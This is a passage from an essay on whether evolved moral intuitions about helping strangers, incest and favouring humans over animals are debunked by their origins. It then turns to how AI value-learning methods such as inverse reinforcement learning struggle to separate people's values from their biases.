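A response is not good just because it evolved. If it spread by selection, it once helped people to reproduce, but hostility to outsiders may have spread in the same way. The Social Darwinists opposed state help for the poor and weak because it interfered with natural selection. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, the philosopher Peter Singer (2005) points out that they still needed an ethical argument that such interference is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the morality people actually have, which scientists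 can try to explain, from the way people ought to live.

Learning where a belief came from can still take away a reason for holding it. In *Speciesism and Tribalism*, Jaquet imagines a woman who comes home from a night out and sees a kangaroo at her kitchen table. Then she remembers eating mushrooms that make people hallucinate marsupials. There might still be a kangaroo in the kitchen, but seeing one is no longer a good reason to think so. Similarly, a debunking argument starts from the premise that a moral belief comes from a process that has no connection with the truth. It concludes that the belief is unjustified, not that it is false.

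### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the philosopher Sharon Street (2006) uses evolution to attack a theory about all values. The theory is realism, which holds that some things are good or bad whatever anyone feels or thinks about them, even after reflection. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value.
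2. According to realists, some truths about value do not depend on anyone's attitudes.
3. Selection either led people towards these independent truths or had no connection with them.
4. If it had no connection with them, most of our values are probably wrong, because only an extraordinary coincidence would have made them right.
5. If it led people towards them, it did so because recognising these truths helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce.
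6. A better explanation of our values does not mention independent truths at all.
7. Realists must therefore accept either widespread error or a poor scientific explanation, so we should reject realism.

Street thinks that selection acted on feelings simpler than moral judgements, such as the pull towards feeding one's young, and that these feelings later influenced people's moral judgements, which are not themselves inherited. She expects that if humans had evolved to be more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, our considered views about killing infants would be different too.

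A realist might object to the fourth premise by arguing that centuries of reasoning have corrected our evolved biases. Street replies that people can test a value only against their other values, so if most of those are also wrong, the testing will not bring anyone closer to the truth.

The sixth premise rests on a comparison with ordinary facts. Noticing a fire helps an animal survive because fires burn. It is much harder to see how anyone would benefit from noticing an independent truth that parents ought to care for their children. Ancestors who felt that they should care for their children left more descendants simply because they did care for them. The same explanation works for tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse. If the beliefs behind those tendencies are false, people cannot have come to hold them by noticing a truth.

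Street's first premise is much more secure for partiality to relatives and the wish to return favours than for some other values. She also thinks selection explains why people take killing a human more seriously than killing an animal. That is doubtful, because selection does not favour concern for a whole species, as Singer points out.

#### How realists reply

Some realists identify goodness with a natural fact, such as whatever makes people flourish, and suggest that selection could have made people good at noticing it. Street answers that we would have to rely on our evolved values to work out which natural fact is goodness, so the same dilemma arises.

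Others say that the ability to recognise moral truths is a by-product of general intelligence. People can do astrophysics, though nobody thinks that selection favoured it. The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Jaquet quotes, says that humans can similarly see stars because eyes that evolved for seeing things on Earth also respond to starlight. Street thinks that recognising independent moral truths would take a specialised ability, which is no more likely to have arisen by accident than an eye. Her comparison assumes that moral truths are very unlike the other things people reason about, which a realist need not accept. But astronomers can check their theories against observations, and it is not clear what moral theories could be checked against.

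Pain looks like a good case for realism, since it seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it. Street points out that some patients, after taking certain drugs, say they have the same sensation but no longer mind it. If that sensation still counts as pain, it no longer seems bad in itself. But if pain has to be something the sufferer minds, whether it is bad depends on the sufferer's attitude. A realist could accept this last point and still say that a sensation someone hates is bad for them whatever anyone judges. That would be a more modest realism than the one Street attacks.

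The most direct reply assumes that survival is good. If it is, selection led creatures to a true belief by favouring those that valued their survival, even though the belief's truth played no part. Critics object that this assumes one of the beliefs in question. In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) argues that realists have one tenable answer to the dilemma if a certain claim about value is true and another if it is false, so the dilemma gives them no new reason to worry.

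Finally, the argument may prove too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes the common response that it would also undermine realism about reasons for belief. The claim that what we ought to believe depends on our attitudes is harder to accept than the same claim about what we ought to do. Street accepts that her argument probably extends to reasons for belief, but many philosophers would rather give up one of her premises.

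Street concludes that values depend on the attitudes of those who hold them. On one version of this view, a person has a reason to do something if they would still think so after making all their value judgements fit together, which philosophers call reaching reflective equilibrium. People can therefore be wrong about their own values. For example, a man who thinks that foreigners matter less is mistaken if that belief would not survive comparison with everything else he values. The hardest consequence of her view to accept is that he is not mistaken if the belief would survive.

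### Singer and the footbridge

Singer thinks some values are more trustworthy than others. He starts from two versions of the trolley dilemma. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people would throw the switch but not push the stranger.

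Philosophers have looked for a principle that justifies the difference. Singer doubts there is one, and relies on brain scans by Joshua Greene and colleagues. Areas of the brain associated with emotion were more active when people considered "personal" acts, such as pushing someone, than acts such as throwing a switch. The minority who approved of personal acts that minimised harm took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome a first reaction. Singer calls these results preliminary, but they fit his evolutionary explanation. For most of human history people could only hurt each other at close range, so the thought of pushing someone triggers an emotional reaction that the thought of throwing a switch does not. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago. In his view, the rational answer is to push, because five deaths are worse than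 one.

He also distrusts the condemnation of Julie and Mark, the brother and sister in Haidt's story. That example is weaker than it seemed in 2005, because Royzman and colleagues later found that most people who condemned the couple expected the incest to do harm.

The obvious objection is that "five deaths are worse than one" is also an intuition. Singer replies that this intuition is rational rather than a product of evolution, because people did not evolve a general love of mankind. He compares it to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's principle that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe".

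Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, finds two problems with arguments like Singer's. They rest on the assumption that there are objective truths about value, which our evolved beliefs could fail to match. They also conflict with the broader argument that Street and others make, because if an evolved origin discredits a belief, it may discredit nearly all our values, not just the ones a critic dislikes. Kahane says critics should at least rule out a similar influence on their own view.

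Singer's principle passes this test only in part. It combines the idea that death is bad with the idea that everyone's death counts equally. Selection does not easily explain the second idea, but a horror of death is about as likely to have evolved as any human feeling. If an evolved origin discredits an idea, Singer is left with equal concern for everyone but no reason to think that death is bad. If it doesn't, he needs some other reason to dismiss the reluctance to push. The lack of an evolutionary explanation also does not show that everyone's death counts equally. People might have learned that idea from their culture, and Singer himself distrusts intuitions about suicide and euthanasia that people have absorbed from Christianity.

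### Feelings as the source of value

Sentimentalists reject the starting point of this debate. According to David Hume, people who examine a cruel act find motives, actions and suffering, but do not find its wrongness until they notice their own disapproval. He wrote that "our sense of duty always follows the common and natural course of our passions". Westermarck, best known for his theory about childhood companions, thought that moral judgements express a kind of resentment or gratitude that people feel with apparent impartiality, and that no moral judgement is objectively true.

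If values come from feelings, explaining the feelings does not discredit the values. Evolution explains why sugar tastes sweet to humans and not to cats, but that does not make people wrong to call it sweet. Pam's mushrooms matter because there is a fact about whether a kangaroo is in her kitchen, and the mushrooms could mislead her about it. Sentimentalists deny that there are such facts about value, so they have no reason to worry that evolution has misled people about them. This is why Kahane says that debunking arguments presuppose objective values.

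Under sentimentalism, feelings can still be mistaken. A man may be angry with a friend over an insult that the friend never made. Hume also thought that people correct their feelings by taking a more general point of view, as when they admit that an enemy is brave. However, somebody has to decide whether, for example, that point of view should include only the members of a community, all humans, or every animal that can suffer. People who disagree about animals will disagree about this too, and their feelings are unlikely to settle it.

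### Debunking the preference for humans

Jaquet has proposed two debunking arguments against the belief that human interests matter more than the similar interests of animals. The first, in *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism*, is that the belief comes from unease about eating meat. Most meat-eaters think it is wrong to harm animals unnecessarily, yet they eat meat. Psychologists call the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs cognitive dissonance. People can relieve it by giving up meat or by deciding that animals do not matter much.

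Jaquet and Florian Cova tested this idea in three online studies. In one, some meat-eaters read an ethical argument for vegetarianism and others read about its health benefits. All then rated how much they agreed with statements such as "We should always elevate human interests over the interests of animals." In all three studies, those who had read about the harm to animals agreed more that humans come first. Jaquet argues that unease is the main cause of this belief, partly because the 81 vegetarians who took part mostly disagreed with the statements. He also cites an experiment in which learning about an animal's intelligence changed people's views of the moral standing of tapirs but not of pigs.

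In *Why Do We Believe Humans Matter More than Other Animals?*, Hill and Bertrand (2020) reply that the unease may only strengthen a belief that people already have. Average ratings were slightly higher with the ethical material (between 3.8 and 4.2) than without it (between 3.6 and 3.8). Hill and Bertrand compare this to an imaginary survey in the United States before the Civil War, in which slave owners become more racist after reading an argument against slavery. It would not follow that owning slaves was the main cause of racism, since many people who owned none were racist too. Similarly, many people who would never eat a dog think that dogs matter less than humans. To debunk the belief, Jaquet would also have to show that its other causes have no connection with the truth.

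Jaquet's own figures support their caution. Among about 1,500 meat-eaters, the correlation between how often people ate meat and how strongly they put humans first was 0.17, so the two shared only about 3 per cent of their variation. How often someone eats meat is a rough measure of unease, but if unease were a main cause of putting humans first, the correlation should probably be stronger.

In his second argument, Jaquet blames group loyalty. People readily divide others into "us" and "them" and favour their own side, even when experimenters assign the groups at random. In one experiment, British participants matched animal words with French names more often than with English ones, as if they saw both as outsiders. Jaquet distrusts beliefs that come from group loyalty because it evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth, and because it has produced many false beliefs, including racist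 ones. The second reason should persuade even someone who thinks evolution is often a good guide to morality.

The evidence that group loyalty causes the preference for humans is mixed. Jaquet says people favour animals that resemble humans, but in the Polish study dogs did better than chimpanzees when each was compared with humans. Only some participants in Caviola and colleagues' studies seemed to be thinking in terms of loyalty to their own species.

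Jaquet suggests adding the two influences together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is 90 per cent confident that humans matter more, and that 20 points of this confidence come from unease and 25 from group loyalty. Only 45 per cent confidence would then be justified, so they should no longer hold the belief. But nobody has measured these shares, and if each influence accounted for 10 points, 70 per cent confidence would still be justified.

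In *The Speciesism Debate*, Hopster (2019) agrees that intuitions in favour of humans are a promising target for debunking, because they benefit the people who have them and tend to go with racism and sexism. But he finds the evidence about meat incomplete and Jaquet's definition of speciesism too broad. Jaquet defines it as the belief that there is a morally relevant difference between humans and other animals. That makes even Singer a speciesist, since he thinks death can be a greater loss to a being that is aware of its life over time. Singer objects only to giving similar interests unequal weight, and interests often differ. For example, a human parent may grieve for a lost child for years, whereas a green sea turtle never looks after its young. Some people who save the human may therefore be comparing what each victim stands to lose.

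### A human point of view

Bernard Williams defended partiality to humans more directly. He thought ethics is unavoidably a human project, so he rejected Sidgwick's "point of view of the universe". He imagined intelligent but disgusting aliens who threaten to take over the Earth and exterminate humanity. People would call on each other to stand up for human beings, and Williams thought this would be an ethical appeal, much like an appeal to loyalty to one's own culture. People use the same idea when they give someone special consideration for being human.

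Hopster replies that having an idea of loyalty to one's species does not show that we should act on it, since racists have an idea of loyalty too. Jaquet adds that few people find it obvious that everyone should favour their own species, and that philosophers accept this principle mainly because it supports their existing beliefs about humans and animals. If a debunking argument undermines those beliefs, it also undermines the principle.

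Williams's example shows that "they are human" can be an intelligible reason, and that a person can have values without first adopting a neutral view of the universe. It is less relevant to how humans treat animals on farms and in laboratories, because humans fighting off extermination are defending their lives, and they could do that without thinking that an alien's pain matters less than their own. Hopster suggests a different defence, that culture and accumulated knowledge make most human lives unusually rich. But that defence depends on how rich a life is, and some human lives have little of this richness.

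### Sorting the three cases

The table applies the main positions to the three cases, including the difference between avoiding incest oneself and condemning it in others.

| | Helping a stranger | Sex between siblings | Putting human lives first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street | A value for anyone whose other values support it | Private aversion is neither. Condemning a harmless couple is an error for someone who thinks that only harm is wrong | A value or an error, depending on the person's other values |
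| Singer | A value, because a stranger's good counts equally | Private aversion is neither. Disgust gives no reason to condemn a harmless couple | An error when the interests at stake are alike |
| Sentimentalists | A value, because people approve of it even when they do not benefit | Private aversion is neither. Condemnation expresses a value if it survives knowledge of the facts | A value if people still feel it from a general point of view |
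| Williams | A value, since the stranger's being human is a reason to help | His argument does not apply | A value, as a form of loyalty |

All four could accept the same account of how the responses evolved. They disagree about whether only harm is wrong, whether everyone's good counts equally and whether loyalty to a group is a good reason to act. Their answers are normative premises, claims about what matters or what people ought to do, and biological evidence does not establish them.

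Street might object that she needs no such premise. She says an alien with completely different values could follow her argument and reach the same conclusion about what values are. That may be right, but the conclusion establishes only what would make a response an error. We would have to know what else a particular woman values to find out whether she is wrong to put humans first, and those other values are the normative premises.

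The strongest objection is that debunking arguments rely on a premise about knowledge, not ethics. We can tell that Pam should distrust her eyes without knowing anything about kangaroos. However, we know that the mushrooms cause false beliefs because we have other ways to check what is in a kitchen, whereas we can check evolved values only against other values. If we assume that survival is good, selection looks like a fairly reliable guide. If we assume that strangers matter as much as relatives, it looks like a poor one. If we assume nothing, we have no more reason to distrust the preference for humans than the belief that suffering is bad. Jaquet's argument from group loyalty likewise works only if we already know that racism is wrong.

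The objection succeeds better with Jaquet's argument about meat. The same unease leads people to deny that animals feel pain and to insist that they need meat to be healthy, and scientists can check both beliefs without moral assumptions. If people form such beliefs because they are convenient, we have some reason to distrust other convenient beliefs that come from the same unease, including moral ones. But this only weakens the support for the belief that humans matter more than other animals. To show that the belief is mistaken, Jaquet has to add that merely biological differences do not matter morally, and no experiment on meat-eaters could establish that.

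## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about values

A woman who wonders whether her preference for humans is a value or an error can compare it with everything else she cares about, but a machine that learns from her behaviour must first infer what those things are. Researchers call this task value learning, and they pursue it because human values are very hard to write down in full. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, imagine a household robot that serves the family pet for dinner because it has information about the pet's nutritional value but not about the family's love for it.

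### Inferring goals from choices

The best-known method for learning values from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, and the machine learns by trial and error to score as highly as it can. This works well for chess, where a win can score 1 and a loss −1, but it is hard to write a reward function for scrambling an egg. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine instead searches for the reward function that best explains the human behaviour it observes.

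Economists have long used similar methods. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of car buyers in Denmark, where taxes on new cars had always been high. Because the researchers estimated what buyers wanted, not just what they bought, they could predict the effect of lower taxes that Denmark had hardly ever tried. The largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of drew on 110 million Google Maps trips. It estimated how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

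People do not always choose what is best for them, so the method needs an assumption about how their choices vary. The standard one is

P(a) ∝ exp(βu(a))

where P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, u(a) is the value of that option to them, and β measures how reliably they choose the better option. When β is 0, they choose at random. If one of two options is better by 1, they choose it 73 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 95 per cent of the time when β is 3. For an action with later consequences, u(a) includes the rewards the person expects to follow.

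The variation may come from mistakes, but economists usually assume that the person knows something the observer does not. For example, someone who saves a dog from a fire and leaves a stranger behind may have panicked, or she may have seen that the stranger was already dead.

### One rescue, three explanations

Suppose someone saves a human over a dog 95 per cent of the time. With two options, the formula becomes

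ln(P(human) / P(dog)) = β × (u(human) − u(dog))

The left side, the log odds, is ln(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.94, so any β and value difference that multiply to 2.94 fit the data. The person may also favour humans for reasons unrelated to how much they value them, and then the right side also needs a bias term.

| Explanation | Value difference | β | Group bias | Saves the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values the human more and chooses fairly reliably | 2.94 | 1 | 0 | 95% |
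| Values the human far more but chooses less reliably | 5.89 | 0.5 | 0 | 95% |
| Values both equally but is biased towards humans | 0 | 1 | 2.94 | 95% |

The difference between the first two rows is often harmless. As *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, changing how randomly a person chooses has the same effect on their behaviour as scaling all their rewards up or down by the same factor, which leaves the order of their preferences unchanged. The difference matters if a machine has to compare the strength of two people's preferences, or if one person chooses more carefully in some situations than in others.

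Uneven care can reverse the ranking a learner infers. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example in which a person values options A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0. The person hardly notices the difference between A and the others but sees the difference between B and C clearly. They might then choose A over B 60 per cent of the time, A over C 60 per cent, and B over C 88 per cent. Most choices in every pair are correct, yet a learner that assumes a constant β will rank B above A.

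Inattention can also look like indifference. If a shopper buys eggs from caged hens half the time and free-range eggs the other half, she may not care about hens, or she may care a great deal but find the labels confusing. Xing describes such choices as hard either because the options are close in value or because the difference between them is hidden. The usual model treats both cases as a small difference in value.

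The third row of the table has much larger consequences, because a machine acting on that explanation would have no reason to prefer either the human or the dog, while a machine acting on the first would save the human. Changing the number of dogs does not help to decide between the two explanations. If each extra dog lowers the log odds of saving the human by 0.5, then with one human against five dogs the log odds are 2.94 − 2 = 0.94, and the person saves the human 72 per cent of the time. Both explanations predict this, because the same 2.94 is part of the human's value in the first and bias in the third. Xing proves more generally that, whatever values an observer assigns to the options, some set of biases will produce exactly the choices that people make.

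### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem extends well beyond this one model. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's skill, mistakes and biases. Even if an observer knows what the person would do in every situation, every possible reward function fits that behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. This is because any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the known behaviour whatever the reward function is.

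This leaves a machine with no safe way to act on the behaviour it has observed. Whatever it does, its result will fall short of the best possible one under at least one reward function that fits the person's behaviour. That shortfall will be at least half of the largest one possible.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Take a woman who never sleeps with her brother. Her behaviour, here and in the rest of her life, fits all of these descriptions:

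- She dislikes the idea of incest and generally acts on her likes and dislikes, with some mistakes.
- She wants nothing at all and just behaves as she does.
- All she ever wants is to do whatever she is about to do.
- She wants to sleep with her brother, but in this and everything else she does the opposite of what she wants.

The second and third descriptions are among the simplest, because they add almost nothing to a description of her behaviour. The first is probably much longer, since it has to specify every bias and its strength. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a person would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this difference in length but do not prove it. They do prove that the fourth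 description is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses the sign of both the wants and the planner. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposites.

Nobody believes the fourth description. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we reject it because we already assume people are roughly competent at getting what they want, and that we do not learn this from watching them. They call it a normative assumption and compare their result to Hume's argument that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. Natural selection does not supply the assumption either. Selection acts on behaviour, so a creature that wanted the opposite of everything useful, and always failed to get it, would leave as many descendants as one that wanted useful things and got them.

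The result does not prevent useful route recommendations, because hardly anyone disputes that drivers want to arrive or that a wrong turn is a mistake, but it is a serious obstacle where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. It also concerns only what can be inferred from behaviour alone. Evidence about how the brain reaches a decision might rule out some of the four descriptions, though someone would still have to say which brain processes count as values.

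### Kinship or a shared childhood?

More varied data can resolve some ambiguities. In ordinary families, the people someone grows up with are nearly always relatives, so a learner that studies only those families cannot tell whether people follow a rule about relatives or a rule about those they grew up with.

| Pair | If people avoid relatives | If people avoid childhood companions |
|---|---|---|
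| Siblings raised together | Aversion | Aversion |
| Unrelated people raised apart | No aversion | No aversion |
| Siblings raised apart | Aversion | No aversion |
| Adopted child and a child of the same family | No aversion | Aversion |

Only the last two rows distinguish the rules, so a learner that initially assigns the rules equal probability will still do so however many ordinary families it observes. If it adopts the kinship rule, it will wrongly predict that adoptive siblings will be attracted to each other as often as strangers are, and that separated siblings will feel an aversion when they meet as adults.

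Even the unusual families provide little information, because most pairs of people never become a couple. Suppose two people with no aversion have a 1 per cent chance of becoming a couple, and two people with an aversion have none. Each adoptive pair that does not become a couple then raises the odds in favour of the childhood rule by about 1 per cent. Starting from even odds, it would take around 230 such pairs to reach ten to one. The 14 kibbutz marriages present the same difficulty, because they may or may not be fewer than chance would produce. Taiwan's minor marriages are more useful because the families made the couples marry.

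*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) addresses a general version of this problem. Behaviour only partly reveals how an agent represents the world, including which features it connects with reward. So when circumstances change, an observer may only be able to narrow the agent's next action down to a set of possibilities.

Finding the right rule would still not settle what people value. Suppose a dating service correctly learned that growing up together leads to sexual aversion. It might then introduce a man to a sister he had never met, and both would probably be horrified to find out. Their attraction depends on whether they grew up together, but they also care whether they are related, which is what that cue indicates. A learner that observed only whom people find attractive would miss this, however many families it studied.

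### Experiments and reaction times

A machine could also intervene instead of just watching. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns how often each one turns out well. Suppose a volunteer wants to help grateful people. At one shelter 80 per cent of people are grateful, and at another 40 per cent, but she mistakes a quarter of the ungrateful people for grateful ones, so the rates seem to her to be 85 and 55 per cent. Her choices will follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased volunteer at shelters where those are the true rates. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which of the two volunteers she is.

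The result is more hopeful for confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. The observer secretly arranges a run of failures for the user's favourite option. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased one explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. With a long enough run, the observer can tell the two apart almost perfectly. The test can fail for a fixed bias that does not depend on what the user believes, such as the volunteer's.

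This method requires deceiving or disappointing people on purpose, which may be acceptable with film recommendations but not with many moral choices. Researchers cannot stage real drownings or assign children to families. They must also describe the bias in advance, so the test can show whether someone has that bias but not whether some other influence on their choices should count as a bias.

Reaction times are easier to collect. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was greatest. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference, but its reaction time gave some. People also varied greatly in how often they chose correctly when they saw the same difference.

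The speed of a choice could therefore help a learner distinguish a small difference in value from poor attention. It is less useful for distinguishing value from bias, because a strong bias could also make a choice quick. Singer, for example, took fast disapproval of pushing a man off a footbridge as a sign of an emotional reaction that people should overrule. Someone else could take the same speed as a sign that people deeply value not using others in that way.

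### Modelling known mistakes

Some researchers build particular mistakes into the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues on programs that estimate people's preferences and also their biases, such as planning too few steps ahead or giving too little weight to the future. Such a program could infer that a man who never saves for retirement still cares about his old age. The standard model would usually infer that he doesn't, because it treats mistakes as random and he makes the same one every month.

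This works best when people agree that something is a mistake. The man, for example, may well say he wishes he saved more. People disagree about whether the preference for human lives is a mistake. A programmer who includes a group bias in the planner has sided with Singer, while one who leaves it out has sided with Williams, and more data will not show which of them was right.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a less detailed correction for systems that learn from people's choices between two answers. The learner assumes a lower β wherever bias is likely, so those choices have less influence. This helps if the learner has other evidence about the same values, but it can make matters worse if there is none. In the rescue example, halving β doubled the value difference the learner would infer. A lower β also treats choices as more random, whereas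 a group bias pushes them in one direction.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests learning how people behave from cases where their rewards are known. Researchers could give people tasks with known goals, observe their mistakes, and use these to interpret other behaviour. But someone has to specify those rewards. If a researcher assumed that players in a public-goods game want only money, a learner would treat every contribution as a mistake. That may be right for many who contributed when their groupmates were computers, but it would be wrong for anyone who gave to real people out of kindness.

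### Asking people

Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to asking people what they value, because people's answers are behaviour too. To learn from the answers, a learner has to assume that people know their own values and report them honestly. This is often reasonable, but answers can change with trivial things like the order of the questions. People also tend to miss their own biases, and studies have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

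A questionnaire can also force people to rank things they cannot compare. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows that a perfectly rational person with two competing standards will look unreliable if she always has to pick one option. More than a third of the American children in Wilks and colleagues' study said they could not decide between a human and a dog. If they had been required to choose, their answers might have looked like carelessness or weak preferences.

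Even accurate answers may not be a good guide to how a machine should act. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, object that "few people tell the truth" does not imply that lying is ethical. They think the Moral Machine website should have been called "Opinions about a Machine". They also criticise a proposal to add up its visitors' preferences and treat the winning option as right, noting that a Pennsylvania convention voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny black men the vote.

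Kim and colleagues would instead base a machine's behaviour on values such as honesty and fairness, or on principles that do not depend on intuition. One such principle is that a person's reasons for an act must still make sense if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. This rules out stealing a watch simply because one can get away with it, since shops would stop leaving watches unguarded if everyone did this. But the principle seems unlikely to settle whether a human matters more than a dog, because everyone could consistently save the human first or save whoever was closer.

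A machine could also try to predict what people would value after careful reflection, which is close to Street's account of what values are. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that philosophers still disagree about such reflection and have never defined it precisely enough for a machine to carry it out. The outcome could also depend on chance, since someone who thinks about a drowning child and then about factory farms might reach different conclusions from someone who thinks about them in the opposite order.

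### Emotions shared with other mammals

Since a learner has to start with some assumptions, several researchers have looked for them in biology. Sarma and Hay suggest starting from the emotions humans share with other mammals. They divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural development. For the mammalian part, they use seven systems that the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp identified from animals' behaviour and brain anatomy.

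| System | What it leads an animal to do |
|---|---|
| Seeking | Explore, and look for food or shelter |
| Rage | Attack a threat |
| Fear | Freeze at first, and then perhaps flee |
| Lust | Court and mate |
| Care | Look after its young and others it is attached to |
| Panic/grief | Seek company after a painful separation |
| Play | Form bonds and practise skills |

A learner that begins with roughly the right assumptions should need fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes while it learns. Sarma and Hay also hope that many conflicts between cultures will prove shallower than they look, like a disagreement between two friends about whether to eat Indian or Italian food. If one really wants something spicy and the other wants noodles, both might be happy with Thai.

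The seven systems provide little guidance on the three cases in this report. Care explains kindness to children and companions better than kindness to strangers. Disgust, which is central to most research on incest, is not one of the seven. Many mammals show no general reluctance to mate with relatives, so a learner that started from mammals might expect less sexual aversion between siblings than humans have. None of the seven systems implies that a human life matters more than a dog's, although knowing about care might keep a robot from cooking a pet.

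Scientists also disagree about whether such systems exist in the form Panksepp described. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that the brain constructs emotions from bodily sensations, past experience and learned concepts. In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, Aliman and Kester (2019) use her work to criticise the popular picture of the brain as a newer layer of reason on top of older, animal emotions. Sarma and Hay rely on something like this picture when they match mammalian values to the lower parts of the brain and human cognition to the cortex.

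Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, acknowledge that researchers hotly dispute how far emotions are innate. They propose a programme to replicate the most important findings before anyone builds them into a machine. In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) divide human values differently, into reward systems shared by all mammals, human elaborations of them such as gift giving and group membership, and the products of deliberation and culture. This division can more easily include altruism toward non-relatives, but a learner cannot tell from it which gifts or groups people care about.

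Aliman and Kester say that affect, a basic sense of pleasantness and arousal, is part of every moral judgement. They also argue that a machine should evaluate the whole change from one situation to another, including who caused it and how, from the viewpoint of a particular person. A machine that looked only at outcomes would treat a man drowning by accident the same as a man being drowned by his brother. But the machine could learn from these changes only if people rated them, and Aliman and Kester admit that rating them one by one would be impractical.

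### Feelings, rewards and learned values

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) treats feelings as part of values. It defines human values as concepts that have come to feel good or bad in themselves because people associate them with past rewards. A machine could map what a person finds rewarding, then which concepts feel good or bad to them, and use this map to predict how they would judge new situations.

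Sotala has good reasons for not inferring values from choices alone. In one task, children receive the sweets on the tray they do not point to. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with more sweets, even though they know this rule. A system that saw only their choices would infer that they want fewer sweets. People can also want a drug that they no longer enjoy. Sotala therefore prioritises what people like over what they merely want, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture.

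He uses incest as an example. If the Westermarck effect makes a woman find the idea of sex with her brother repellent, she attaches a negative feeling to the concept of sibling incest and so condemns Julie and Mark. This explanation runs into the moralization problem. A machine that inferred moral views from feelings would have been wrong about the adults raised in kibbutz peer groups, who on average thought sex between peers was less wrong than speeding.

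Sotala acknowledges several weaknesses in his theory. It does not yet make new, testable predictions. It leaves out the less emotional reasoning that affects some moral judgements. The brain may also have several systems that learn from reward, and these could conflict.

The theory usefully proposes that evolution influences values by shaping what animals find rewarding. Sotala describes simulations in which agents could not do anything useful for reproduction until halfway through their lives. The most successful agents found it rewarding to practise simple skills during childhood, which may be why children enjoy play.

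Steven Byrnes and Alex Turner, who both work on AI safety, have argued that genes specify only fairly crude reward signals and that people learn their values from those signals. A genome might contain a mechanism that weakens sexual interest in anyone who was constantly around in early childhood, but it cannot contain the concept of a brother, which a child has to learn after birth. The child later learns the word "brother" and connects the feeling with it, much as Sesardic suggested in his answer to the representation problem.

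If this is right, a machine could not infer what someone values from even a complete list of innate rewards. It would also need information about what that person had experienced. BaYaka and Bandongo children, for example, presumably have much the same innate responses, but they learn different rules about sharing. Some signals may be less crude, however. People who saw their mother care for a newborn sibling are more generous to that sibling, which suggests a mechanism that responds to a fairly specific scene.

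### Evolutionary psychology as a definition of values

Some writers on AI safety propose to define human values as the preferences that evolution gave people, and to have machines learn them by completing evolutionary psychology. These writers accept that the science is far from complete. One attraction of the proposal is that scientists can investigate evolved preferences without waiting for philosophers to agree on an ethical theory.

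Evolutionary knowledge can help a learner consider the right explanations. Someone who knows that people cannot see genetic relatedness will take the childhood rule seriously from the start and will know to look for adoptive families. This is a reason to use evolutionary psychology as evidence about what people feel, but not to define what they value.

Defining human values as evolved preferences includes too much. A taste for sugar evolved, and hostility to outsiders may have too. Supporters answer that people can reflect on evolved preferences and correct those that now do harm. But then which preferences count depends on reflection, and the definition faces all the difficulties of predicting what people would think after reflection. The definition also leaves out values that natural selection does not easily explain, such as equal concern for all human beings.

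Armstrong and Mindermann consider the related idea that behaviour which looks irrational today might have been rational in the environment where humans evolved. This could give a learner some idea of how people plan. They object that it would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it wrongly assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. A couple who use contraception, for example, reduce their chances of reproducing without acting against their own goals.

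### Inferring values from other values

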